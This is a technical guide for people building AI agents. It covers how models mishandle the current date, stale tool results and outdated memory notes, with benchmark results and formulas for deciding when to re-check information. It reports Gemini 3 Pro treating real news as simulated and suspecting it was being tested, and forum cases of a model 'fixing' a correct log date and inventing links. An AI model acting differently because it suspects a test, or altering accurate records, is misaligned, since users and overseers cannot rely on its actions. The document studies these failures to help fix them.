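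Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the training cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro as January 2025, so the model had little or no information about the ten months before the conversation. That explains why it assumed the wrong year, but not why it kept doing so after Karpathy pasted in evidence to the contrary. The source of the evidence probably mattered, because the model's own searches returned the same headlines that Karpathy had pasted in. Karpathy could have invented everything he pasted in, whereas users don't normally control search results. However, this was one conversation, and nobody has repeated it under controlled conditions.

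The headlines were true, so the "dead giveaways" the model described were not evidence of forgery. The model had assumed that the date was false and then generated reasons to match. This matters to anyone who relies on a model to spot forgeries.

### What users notice

Posts on Google's developer forum describe the same problem in ordinary work. They are unverified individual reports, so they illustrate the symptoms but are little evidence of how common those symptoms are.

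- **A correct log treated as faulty.** raoul, in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, showed a model a picture of a log with a date in 2026. The model took the date for a bug and tried to fix it, and it would not accept the changes raoul had actually asked for. A reply suggested writing the current date in the prompt.
- **Invented links.** In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding agent was converting a website to another format when the agent offered to add references. The links it added led nowhere. When questioned, it gave as its reason that 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app found several good, current links.
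- **A correct year called an error.** A user in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* shared a picture from a security camera, and the model replied that the year on it was wrong. The user then jokingly claimed to be from the future. The model accepted that and carried on as if it were April 2024.

In the third report, oddly, the model accepted time travel more readily than an ordinary date. Another user in the same thread found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's app and a date in May 2024 in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. Someone replied that the app has tools for finding the date. If so, the difference came from the harness, and a test of a model in one product is weak evidence about the same model in another.

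The faulty-log case is the most worrying for agents. An agent that doubts a date can do more than annoy its user, as a chatbot would. If it has permission to edit files, it can replace accurate records with wrong ones, and the user may not notice until much later.

### The right date and the wrong answer

In January 2026, Futurism asked several AI products whether 2027 was next year. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said that 2027 was two years away from "the current year (2026)" and that next year was 2028. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, first said no and then corrected itself. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

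Claude Sonnet 4.5 first answered that 2027 was not next year, then correctly stated that the date was Thursday, 15 January 2026, and concluded in the same sentence that next year would be 2027. It then corrected the contradiction. A missing date can't explain the error, since the model stated the correct one, and neither can doubt about the date.

One possible explanation is that the model generated "No" before it had written down the date or worked anything out. "No" was the right answer in 2025 and every earlier year, so training would have made it the more likely answer. The "two years away" from AI Overviews also fits 2025, so the model may have combined an old answer with the new date. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it resembles the finding that, in small models, a date in the prompt can change the year a model states without changing its verb tenses.

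Models make similar mistakes with weekdays. One user in the thread about the Gemini API asked several Gemini models for the day of the week for each date in a list from the current year, and the models got many wrong. Another wrote that errors continued in a project full of dates, even with the current date in the system instructions.

When a model has the date but doesn't use it properly, it is better to leave less for the model to work out, for example by writing the weekday next to the date and having ordinary code calculate intervals. Repeating the date won't help. CNOE recommends converting "today" into a full date before calling another service, and reminding users in the answer which day "today" refers to. Asking the model to write the current date before answering a yes-or-no question may also help.

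### Treating the present as hypothetical

A model can also answer correctly while treating the present as fiction. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 blog post, shows this in the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro writes before it answers. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it described the 2026 news reports it had found as resembling an "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the best language models, it called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 fictional.

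Search was on in these cases, so search doesn't always overcome the model's disbelief as it did for Karpathy. Supplying the date didn't overcome it either. When asked about the US vice president, the model concluded in its reasoning that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that the user was testing it. It then noted that the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026 and took this as further evidence of a test.

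The blogger found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after using a lot of time and tokens on imaginary scenarios. One example shows a more serious risk. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model guessed that the user wanted a forecast written as if it were news. A model that acts on that guess will present its predictions as facts. Someone who reads only the final answers won't notice the problem until the model does this.

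The cause is unknown. One commenter on the post suspected a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model. Such training teaches a model to distrust strange claims in its input, and a year of real news it hasn't seen can look strange. Another commenter thought Google could fix the problem by telling the model during training that its knowledge will one day be months out of date and that the news will surprise it.

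### How much doubt is reasonable

Some doubt about a stated date is justified. Developers set false dates on purpose, as in the scheduling test, or by accident, by leaving an old year in a template. A server's clock can be wrong. An attacker might put a false date in a web page to persuade an agent that a secret is no longer secret or that a licence has expired. An agent should therefore trust a date from the harness more than one in a web page.

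Gemini 3's doubt was of another kind, because nothing Karpathy showed it could reduce it. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence makes the flaw clear:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the date is true) ÷ P(evidence if the date is false)

Suppose a model assigns odds of 1 to 9 that the stated date is true, then finds a news report that is 20 times as likely to appear if the date is true. The odds become 20 to 9, or about 69 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the probability to about 98 percent. But if the model's alternative hypothesis is that somebody has staged everything, the reports are equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of reports will change the odds. Treating the date in the prompt as a sign of a test is worse, because it pushes the ratio below 1, and stating the date then lowers the odds that it is true.

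The better correction is to how likely the model considers each date before it looks at the evidence. A model is always used after its training cutoff, so Gemini 3 Pro could have ruled out that it was still 2024. But a model can reason this way only if it knows its correct cutoff, which is a good reason to state the cutoff in the prompt.

Suspecting a test is also no reason for an agent to act differently, because a user with a real date and a developer testing with a false one both want the agent to act on the date it was given. However, if the agent has conflicting dates and is about to do something that depends on the date and is hard to undo, such as deleting expired records, it should call a clock tool or ask the user, and then accept the answer.

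A few lines in the system prompt can cover most of this, such as "The user's local date is Saturday, 5 December 2026 (UTC−8), from the server's clock. Your training data ends in January 2025. Expect to see real events, products and officeholders that you do not recognise." This wording is a suggestion based on the cases above, and nobody has measured how well it works.

### A check before release

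A builder can find most of these faults with the following check. Outputs vary from run to run, so the builder should ask each question several times.

1. **Read the log.** Look at the exact text the model received, as CNOE advises. It should contain the current date, weekday and time zone, and no unexplained second date.
2. **Ask for today's date and weekday with search turned off.** A wrong answer means that the date is missing, out of date or in conflict with one the provider added.
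3. **Ask questions that depend on the date.** Is 2027 next year? Is a meeting that took place yesterday over? If the model gives the right date but fails here, move the calculation into code.
4. **Give the agent a real log from this week that contains an unrelated fault, and ask for a repair.** If it changes the date, it has the date but does not accept it. State the cutoff in the prompt and explain that later dates are real.
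5. **Turn search on and ask about something that happened after the cutoff.** Read the search query and any visible reasoning. An old year in the query, or a remark that the results are simulated, is a fault even if the answer is right.
6. **Set the harness's clock to 11:55 pm on 31 December in Los Angeles, keep the session open past midnight, and repeat steps 2 and 3.** This tests the time zone, the change of year and the updating of the date in one go. If the provider adds its own date, that date won't move with the harness's clock, so the model may give either one.

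## Deciding when earlier information needs checking again

Once an agent can tell how old a tool result is, it has to decide whether to answer from that result or call the tool again. Suppose at 4 pm an agent looks up the 6 pm train and finds it is on time. The agent can use that result if the user asks at 4:01 when to leave for the station, but it should check again if the user asks at 5:15.

An agent may rely on a stale result and leave the user waiting an hour for a late train. It may also repeat a call when the answer almost certainly hasn't changed, which wastes time and money and fills the context with duplicates. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Yize Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2026) trace both errors to temporal blindness, or acting as if no time had passed between messages. (Yize Cheng is not the Cheng of *Dated Data*.) An agent that ignores elapsed time will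 tend to make the same choice after a minute as after a day, and for many facts that choice will be wrong in one of the two cases.

### A rule for checking again

Whether to check depends on how likely the fact is to have changed, and on how much an error would cost compared with a check. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the chance that it has changed at least once after time t is

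P(changed) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. Answering from the old result risks an error with this probability, so the agent should check again when

P(changed) × cost of an error > cost of a check

Solving for t gives the age at which a result needs checking:

t = −ln(1 − cost of a check ÷ cost of an error) ÷ λ

The average time between changes is 1/λ. If an error is 50 times as bad as having to check, the agent should check once the chance of a change passes 2 percent, which happens after about a fiftieth of the average time between changes. That is about 7 minutes for a price that changes every six hours on average, and about 15 days for a regulation that changes every two years on average.

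| Cost of an error, in checks | Price that changes every 6 hours | Regulation that changes every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 minutes | 163 days |
| 50 | 7 minutes | 15 days |
| 500 | 43 seconds | 35 hours |

These figures are illustrative and use invented inputs. They show that the seriousness of an error matters as much as the speed of change. An agent chatting about a share price can use an older figure than one about to place an order. If an error is no worse than the effort of a check, the rule never calls for a check.

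The fewer resources a check uses, the sooner it is worth making. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that returns only the word "unchanged" when an agent rereads a file that is still the same, so the second read uses very few tokens. Similarly, a program can ask a web server to send a page only if it has changed, but this rarely helps because most servers send the whole page anyway. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) reports a test on 53 pages in which only 11 percent of the servers replied that nothing had changed.

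### The rule on real web pages

Mansoor and colleagues also tested a version of the rule. Their program, FreshCache, stores the answers to web searches and reuses one only if its estimated chance of being stale is at most 10 percent. This limit amounts to assuming that an error is ten times as bad as having to check.

To estimate the rates, they fetched the pages behind about 8,000 questions and fetched them again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. They used the changes to calculate a half-life for each type of fact, which is the time it takes half of the pages to change. Since an answer can draw on several pages, they assumed that it goes stale 1.5 times as fast as a single page. The last column below follows from their formula.

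| Type of fact | Half-life of a page | Longest reuse of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Company facts and policies | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Financial and other news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Traffic, weather and live streams | 30 seconds (assumed) | Never reused |

The 22-day half-life for history is implausibly short because the researchers counted any change to a page's main text. They had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, review 396 of the changes, and it judged that only 34 percent would have made the stored answer wrong. For history and definitions, the figure was 1 change in 22. A developer who estimates λ from page changes will therefore check too often, especially for facts that rarely change.

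After 24 hours, FreshCache avoided 98 percent of new searches, and 3.3 percent of what it reused came from pages that had changed. Often it reused only the list of links and read the pages again. A simpler store with a fixed expiry time for each type of fact avoided 72 percent of searches, and 14.9 percent of what it reused was stale. FreshCache did much worse on DailyQA, a separate set of questions about sport, finance and current events. It reused an answer for a quarter of those questions, and 16 percent of the reused answers were wrong when a new search would have been right. Rates measured on one set of facts may therefore be far off for another.

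### Where a constant rate misleads

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at every moment. Many facts don't behave like this:

- **Scheduled changes.** A tax rate may stay the same all year and change on 1 January. An agent that checked it on 30 December should check again on 2 January, even if the average rate would allow a much longer wait.
- **Quiet and busy periods.** A share price doesn't move while the exchange is closed, and most web pages change during working hours.
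- **Processes that are moving towards an end.** A parcel that is out for delivery becomes more likely to have arrived with each hour, so its rate of change rises.
- **Changes the agent makes itself.** If it books the last room, its earlier list of free rooms is out of date at once.

Facts in the same group can also change at very different rates. Suppose half the pages in a group change every hour on average and the other half every thousand hours. About 51 percent will have changed after a day. A single rate fitted to that figure predicts that 3 percent will change within the first hour, but the true share is 32 percent. Mansoor and colleagues found a form of this problem when they fitted their rates to the one-hour data and tested them at 24 hours. The stale share was 3.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent when they fitted and tested on the same data. They attribute this to using a single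 rate, which can't describe both rapid early changes and slow later ones.

For an agent with a handful of tools, a rough limit for each is probably enough. A developer can use the formula to set each limit and add an expiry date wherever a change is scheduled.

### How TicToc tests the decision

Cheng and colleagues built TicToc to test whether models make this decision as people would. It contains 1,864 conversations between users and agents in 76 scenarios. The information changes slowly in 29 scenarios (such as an airline's baggage rules), at a medium pace in 25 (such as parcel tracking), and fast in 22 (such as the price in a live auction). GPT-4o wrote the conversations from hand-written examples, GPT-4.1 filtered out unsuitable ones, and the researchers inspected the rest.

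Each conversation ends with a message that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result, if that result still holds. The user may repeat a question, compare two things the agent looked up earlier, or ask whether a booking went through. The message contains no hint such as "try again now". Every conversation comes in three copies that differ only in the time before this last message. The researchers drew the gaps at random around these averages:

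| How fast the information changes | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| At a medium pace | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

That gives 5,592 samples. For each one, at least five people, a mix of students and paid crowdworkers, chose between answering directly and calling a tool. They could also answer that they were unsure but leaned one way. The researchers rejected surveys in which someone repeatedly wanted a tool call after a short gap but not after a longer one. They then dropped the samples without a clear preference, leaving 3,016.

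People preferred a tool call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904, according to the summary of *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) on co-author Zahra Sodagar's website. These counts may be swapped. The researchers averaged the judgments on a scale from 0 to 3, and the paper's description of its training experiment puts direct answers at 0 and tool calls at 3, but its main text seems to reverse them. The scoring itself is probably right, because a prompt that told models to call a tool after long gaps raised the strongest models' scores, and it would have lowered them if the labels had been reversed.

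### Why always calling the tool scores 50 percent

TicToc's measure is the normalised alignment rate. It is the average of two shares:

rate = ½ × (share of "call" samples where the model called + share of "answer" samples where it did not)

A model that always calls gets 100 percent of the "call" samples right and none of the others, so it scores ½ × (100 + 0) = 50 percent. A model that never calls also scores 50 percent, and so does one that calls at random, no matter how often.

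Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading. *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2025), an earlier version of the paper with 34 scenarios and 12 models, had 1,147 samples where people wanted a tool call and only 232 where they did not. A model that always made a call would have been 83 percent accurate without considering how much time had passed.

Under this formula, a rate of 65 percent means the model called a tool 30 percentage points more often when people wanted a call than when they did not. For example, it might have called a tool in 80 percent of the cases where people wanted a call and 50 percent of the cases where they did not.

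### What the models did

Without timestamps, the 18 models in the full study scored close to 50 percent. High scores were unlikely because the three copies of each conversation were then identical. A model could beat chance by calling a tool more often for questions about auctions than for questions about baggage rules, which may be how the best model in the earlier version reached just over 60 percent.

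With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. In the earlier version, the larger commercial models improved a little, while three small open ones (Ministral-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) got worse. All 12 models called tools more often with timestamps, even when people thought a call was unnecessary. Their tool use seems to have depended more on whether timestamps were present than on how much time had passed.

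Poor arithmetic doesn't explain why the models used elapsed time badly when deciding whether to check information again. Cheng and colleagues also gave them the gap in words, such as "2 minutes passed", so that they had nothing to subtract. Most did no better than with timestamps alone, and the few that improved gained at most 4 points.

The models may have relied on the length of the conversation instead. Among conversations with similar time gaps, they called tools more often in those with more messages. Message count is no better a guide to elapsed time than transcript length.

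Reasoning before answering did not help either. In the earlier version, Qwen3-8B scored practically the same with reasoning switched on or off. According to Sodagar's summary, the models rarely mentioned time in their reasoning. Sometimes a model concluded that it needed a tool call and then answered without one, or concluded that it didn't need one and then made it anyway.

The researchers also tried two prompts. One was a general reminder: "Note that the environment may be dynamic. Be aware of the time elapsed." It had little or no effect. The other added two worked examples. In one, an agent that has measured a plant's soil moisture has no reason to measure it again after five minutes, but should after four days. This prompt clearly helped the strongest reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in the earlier version) but did little for most others.

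These models are old by now, and newer ones may do better. The closest recent evidence comes from *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), in which some of an agent's commands stop working partway through a task. The test counts how often the agent still uses an old command:

| Model | Outdated commands per task |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 |

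An agent may have to try an old command once to discover that it no longer works, so a perfect score may not be zero. The test involves no clock, so it can't show whether these models account for elapsed time. But it does show that some newer models keep acting on outdated information, and that they differ widely. Giving the agent a lasting memory usually reduced the errors, though for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they rose to 2.76 per task. (Stored notes that later ones replace are a problem of their own when an agent resumes old work.)

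A builder can test an agent with TicToc's design by taking a real conversation, changing only the last timestamp, and running it many times with gaps from a few seconds to a few months. The agent should rarely call the tool after short gaps and nearly always call it after long ones. If the share of runs with a call is about the same at every gap, the agent is temporally blind. Running the conversation without timestamps as well would show whether adding them raises the share at every gap.

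### Training models on human preferences

Since prompts did little for most models, Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. One reply in each pair called a tool and the other answered directly.

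The researchers trained the models on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. Live auctions appeared only in the test, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering that auction prices need checking. All five models improved substantially, according to Sodagar's summary, so they had learned something about time that carried over to new subjects. This is the best evidence that small models can learn when to check information again, although the test conversations came from the same generator and used the same pattern of gaps as the training conversations.

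The researchers changed standard DPO so that clear cases would count for more than doubtful ones. The quantity that training reduces for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred reply − gain of rejected reply) − δ)

A reply's gain is how much training has raised the logarithm of its probability, β is a fixed scaling factor, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin δ is the distance between the average human judgment and the scale's midpoint of 1.5. It ranges from 0 when people are evenly split to 1.5 when everyone agrees, in which case the model has to separate the two replies clearly.

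Near-ties affect the training more than the paper suggests when it describes them as adding very little. At the start, both gains are zero and the size of the training update from each case is proportional to σ(δ), which is 0.82 for a unanimous case and 0.52 for a near-tie with δ = 0.1. The near-tie therefore has almost two-thirds as much effect as the unanimous case. Anyone who repeats the experiment and wants near-ties to count for little should give them a lower weight directly.

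A developer who can't train a model can have the harness decide when a result needs checking again. The harness can compare each result's age with the limit for that tool, then either label the result "out of date, check again" or repeat the look-up automatically. Nobody has tested such a label on TicToc, but with it the model wouldn't have to work out whether a result is out of date, as it did when given the time gaps.

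### Is human preference the right yardstick?

A low TicToc score means that a model disagrees with people, but not necessarily that it makes bad decisions. GPT-4o invented the conversations, so nobody can look up whether the old information had changed. The instructions told the judges to consider the elapsed time and how fast the information changes, but not the drawbacks of a call or the consequences of an error. By the rule above, those consequences can reverse the decision. For example, a patient's pulse and a football score may both be a minute old, but only the pulse is worth checking again before nearly every decision.

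Another doubt is that TicToc doesn't report how models handle the samples it dropped, which make up 46 percent of the total. Dropping them makes sense if people hesitated because the two choices were about equally good, since either would then do little harm. But people may also have disagreed because they imagined different consequences, and a developer who knows the consequences could settle some of those cases. Either way, the dropped samples don't explain the models' poor scores, which came from cases that people found easy.

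Researchers can also judge tool calls by their results. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer questions without a tool, with a required tool call, and with a free choice. On a task of describing people and things from real chats, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 with required search, and 0.85 with a free choice, when it searched 32 percent of the time. Picking the better answer to each question afterwards would have given 0.94, with searches on 39 percent of questions. GPT-5.5 therefore searched almost as often as it should have, but on the wrong questions. The 0.94 is an upper limit, since no agent knows in advance which answer will be better.

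Needless calls can also make answers worse. Wu and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-120b already did well on a question without searching, forcing it to search lowered its score in 32 percent of cases. They studied whether a model needs to search at all and did not vary the age of its information. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that calling again when in doubt is harmless, and to judge an agent by its errors and costs as well as by its agreement with people.

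### Check before repeating an action

The rule above is for calls that look something up. Repeating a call that does something, such as sending a message or paying a bill, can do harm. *ToolCaching* (2026), which is about reusing tool results, points out that some calls have irreversible effects. TicToc mixes the two kinds of call. In one type of conversation, the user forgets that the agent has already made a booking and asks for it again, so "call a tool" could mean looking up the booking, which is harmless, or making a second one.

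A failed call creates the same danger after only a few seconds. A tool can report an error or a timeout even though the action succeeded, and an agent that retries may then do it twice. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* gives an example in which a harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and finished.

An agent should check the current state before it acts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a small program that sits between the agent and its tools. After an uncertain result, the program checks whether the action has already had its intended effect and allows a retry only if it has not. This made agents more reliable without any change to the model. Checking first also works after a long gap. If a user asks at 3 pm for a table that the agent already booked at noon, the agent should look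 up the booking and, if it still stands, ask whether the user wants a second table.

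## Resuming a conversation or task after weeks away

On 1 March, Mary discusses with an assistant a medical check-up she has at 9 am on 6 May. The assistant saves notes of the appointment time, the need to fast beforehand, the confirmation form she must bring, and her plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow. On 5 June, she returns to the same conversation and asks how she should plan her evening.

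If Mary had asked on 5 May, the assistant should have told her to fast and go to bed early before her check-up. By 5 June, that advice is a month out of date, although the notes haven't changed. The assistant has to check the current date, see that the appointment date has passed and drop the advice. It also shouldn't assume that the check-up happened, because Mary may have missed or moved it. An agent can replace a stale tool result by calling the tool again, but it may have to ask Mary what happened.

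The note about the appointment is still accurate, and it still answers the question "when was my check-up?" Only its status for planning has changed:

status = upcoming, if now < time of the appointment

status = passed, outcome unknown, if now > time of the appointment and no record shows what happened

### Moving only the clock

This example and definition come from Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, who tested whether models make the switch. They wrote 14 cases in Chinese, including visa interviews, thesis defences and kindergarten admissions, and added five more for some of the tests. In each case, the user returned and asked how to plan the evening, given what the assistant already knew. The researchers kept the earlier conversation and the notes the same and changed only the current date, setting it to 15 days or 1 day before the event and to 30 or 120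 days after it.

They collected 940 responses from five models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, hy3 and qwen3-vl-plus. All but the last show their reasoning. The models got the time in one of five ways:

- The text contained no current date, but the model could call a clock tool.
- The user's message began with the current date and time.
- The transcript already contained a clock call and its result.
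- A note gave today's date and the event's date, and stated whether the event had passed.
- The user asked for advice as of a named date.

Another model, GLM-5.3-flash, judged whether each answer treated the event as upcoming. It was not shown how the tested model had got the time. A second judge from the GPT family gave the same classification in 366 of 379 cases. The table shows the share of answers given after the event that still treated it as upcoming, excluding answers the judge couldn't classify.

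| Model | Clock tool only | Date in message | Clock result supplied | Note that the event has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% | 44% | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 85% | 63% | 55% | 0% |
| hy3 | 19% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 96% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 59% | 24% | 26% | 0% |

Naming a date in the question also worked. When the user named a date 15 days before the event, all 70 answers treated the event as upcoming. When the date was 30 days after the event, none of the 69 answers did.

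### Reading the date and ignoring it

Most of the models checked the time when they needed it. When the message gave no date, the four models with visible reasoning called the clock in 105 of 112 turns after the event. They could also compare dates. Each of the four correctly answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about the two dates when given both.

These four models often failed to use the current date in their answers, even when they had it. Su and colleagues pooled 346 responses in which the model had the date from the clock or the message. In 342 of them, the reasoning stated that the event's date had passed, but in 116 of those, the answer still told the user to prepare for the event.

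In Mary's case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash called the clock, got 5 June, and noted in its reasoning that 6 May was a month ago. It still advised her to write down the appointment details, check her name, ID number and the clinic's address, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, given the same notes and clock reading, left out the preparations and asked which upcoming event she wanted to plan for.

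DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B produced 111 of the 116 contradictions. The problem is severe in some models and absent in others, and a later version of a model can be free of it. Someone who monitors an agent only by reading its reasoning could miss these errors, because the advice was wrong even though the reasoning was right.

The qwen3-vl-plus model failed for a different reason. It never called the clock after the event, so it had no date to use, and supplying one almost eliminated its failures. This model accounted for more than half of the overall improvement from either putting the date in the message or supplying a clock result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already called the clock nearly every time, and supplying a clock result reduced its errors only from 21 to 19 in 25 matched cases. Before choosing a remedy, a builder should check the log for a clock call. If there is none, supplying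 the date may be enough. If the model called the clock but didn't use the result, the harness should do the comparison.

### The event has passed, but did it happen?

The error disappeared when the model didn't have to compare the dates itself. Across 123 matched pairs, the model treated the event as upcoming in 73 answers when it had only a clock tool, and in none when a note stated that the date had passed.

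But 102 of the 189 answers given with that note (54 percent) used wording that suggested the event had been completed. Su and colleagues counted these by searching for certain words, which also catches careful phrases such as "if you have already had your check-up", so the share that assumed completion is probably lower. The assumption can still do harm. A user who missed a visa interview needs to rebook, and an assistant that assumes the interview took place won't mention rebooking. The note should therefore make clear that the outcome is unknown, for example with "no record shows whether the interview took place". Nobody has tested whether that wording solves the problem.

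A longer gap did not help the models recognize that the event's date had passed. When they were given a clock result, 18 of 93 answers treated the event as upcoming after 30 days, and 30 of 93 did after 120 days. When they had only the clock tool, 34 of 55 answers made this error after 30 days and 35 of 55 after 120 days. An agent that handles a one-month absence may still fail after four months.

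The researchers suggest three explanations but tested none of them. A model may read words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" in an old note as relative to the new date. Training to be helpful may push a model to offer a concrete plan, and the old checklist is the only one it has. Or the model may call the clock routinely and then write an answer that doesn't depend on the result. The first explanation would explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash told Mary to try again tomorrow, but not why errors increased as the gap grew, since an old "tonight" is just as wrong after 30 days as after 120.

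The set-up may also have encouraged the error. The notes contained an undated plan to rest "tonight", and the user asked the model to draw on what it already knew. An assistant with dated notes might do better. All the cases were synthetic, with one for each type of event. The conversations were in Chinese, which doesn't mark tense on its verbs, so results in English could differ. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When the researchers repeated 48 cases several times, the verdict stayed the same in only 35.

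### Why a search can't tell an old fact from its replacement

The models in that study had only a few notes to read. An agent that has worked for someone for months may have thousands, too many to fit in its context, so the harness stores them and retrieves the few that best match each question. Some of those notes will record facts that have since changed.

The usual way to find matching notes is similarity search. A program turns each note into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question. It then compares the two lists, *a* and *b*:

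similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. Texts with similar meanings score close to 1.

Suppose an agent notes that "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a change, that "the service runs on port 8080". (A port is the number at which a program accepts connections.) If the user asks which port the service uses, both notes match the question almost equally well. The formula contains no date, so being newer doesn't raise the second note's score.

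The agent also can't use similarity to detect the conflict when it saves the new note. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found that new statements contradicting a stored fact had an average similarity to it of 0.81, while statements rewording the fact averaged 0.80. This makes sense because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. A program that treats very similar notes as duplicates may therefore discard the correction.

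Yadav's solution stores each fact in three parts, such as (service, port, 8000). If a new fact has the same first two parts but a different third part, the program marks the old one as no longer valid. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answered with the old value in 15 to 40 percent of cases with ordinary search and in at most 3 percent with this rule. Yadav was testing his own product, on facts written from templates, which suit the rule well. Ordinary conversation is harder because a new fact doesn't always replace the old one. If a user who speaks French later mentions speaking Spanish, the program must keep both facts.

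### StaleBench: the right note isn't enough

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) is a larger test that uses 892 real facts from the public database Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. A memory system received the versions of each fact in date order and then had to find the current one. In the final test, which used 468 of the facts, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of them.

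An obvious repair is to take the two best matches and put the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with the current fact in first place from 46 to 93 percent. But an agent doesn't answer by copying the first search result. It reads several, and Murshed therefore gave the top five to two models and scored their answers:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen2.5-14B, with dates | GLM-4.6, with dates |
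|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 56% | 61% | 96% | 96% |
| Newer of the two best matches first | 33% | 68% | 96% | 94% |
| Results chosen by subject, old versions kept | 33% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Results chosen by subject, old versions removed | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the two systems returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the other four. Leaving the old versions among those four lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 66 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by about 30. A developer who measured only whether the search found the right fact would have rated the two systems as equal.

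Showing the year of each fact nearly closed the gap. Printing the date next to every stored note is probably the easiest improvement a builder can make in this area. The date has to be the right one, though, because in StaleBench the newest version is always correct, but a real store may contain a late report of an old fact.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, found that a wrong date can badly mislead a model. They gave small Qwen3 models current information together with an outdated note. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the note when it was plainly old, but always did in the version where the note looked most current and trustworthy. Dating the note just one day later than the current information produced most of the date's effect. An agent could mislead itself in the same way by tidying an old note and saving it with today's date, so a note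 should carry the date when somebody observed the fact. In the same study, models of every size answered almost perfectly when the conflict was resolved before they read anything.

In other tests, an outdated fact also did more damage than irrelevant text. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact cut accuracy to 45 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 88 percent for Qwen3-14B. The old versions were often true in the real world and the new ones invented, so some errors may reflect what the models learned in training.

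To remove old versions of a fact, a system must recognise that two notes concern the same thing. Murshed found that a system that matched full names ranked the right fact first in 97 percent of cases, but in only 17 percent when later notes used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. In a smaller test, Graphiti, an open-source memory system, marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its standard search ignored the marks. Ranking valid facts first raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 59 to 89 percent.

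### What a saved note loses

A date shows how old a note is, but not whether the user expected the fact to last. Someone who writes "I am working at Corvida" may mean a temporary job. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues found that models often save this as "the user works at Corvida" (*Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, 2026). They gave three models 381 pairs of statements that differed only in the verb. In 210 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left the other statement unchanged, and it never did the reverse.

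The wording affected what some models did months later. GLM-5.2 acted on a note without asking the user in 64 percent of cases when the note used "works" and 40 percent when it used "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, Kimi K2.6 showed the reverse, and some other models showed none, so no single phrasing will suit every model. Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's own words in the note, with the date. In their test, this restored the difference that rewriting had erased.

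### STALE: changes that nobody announces

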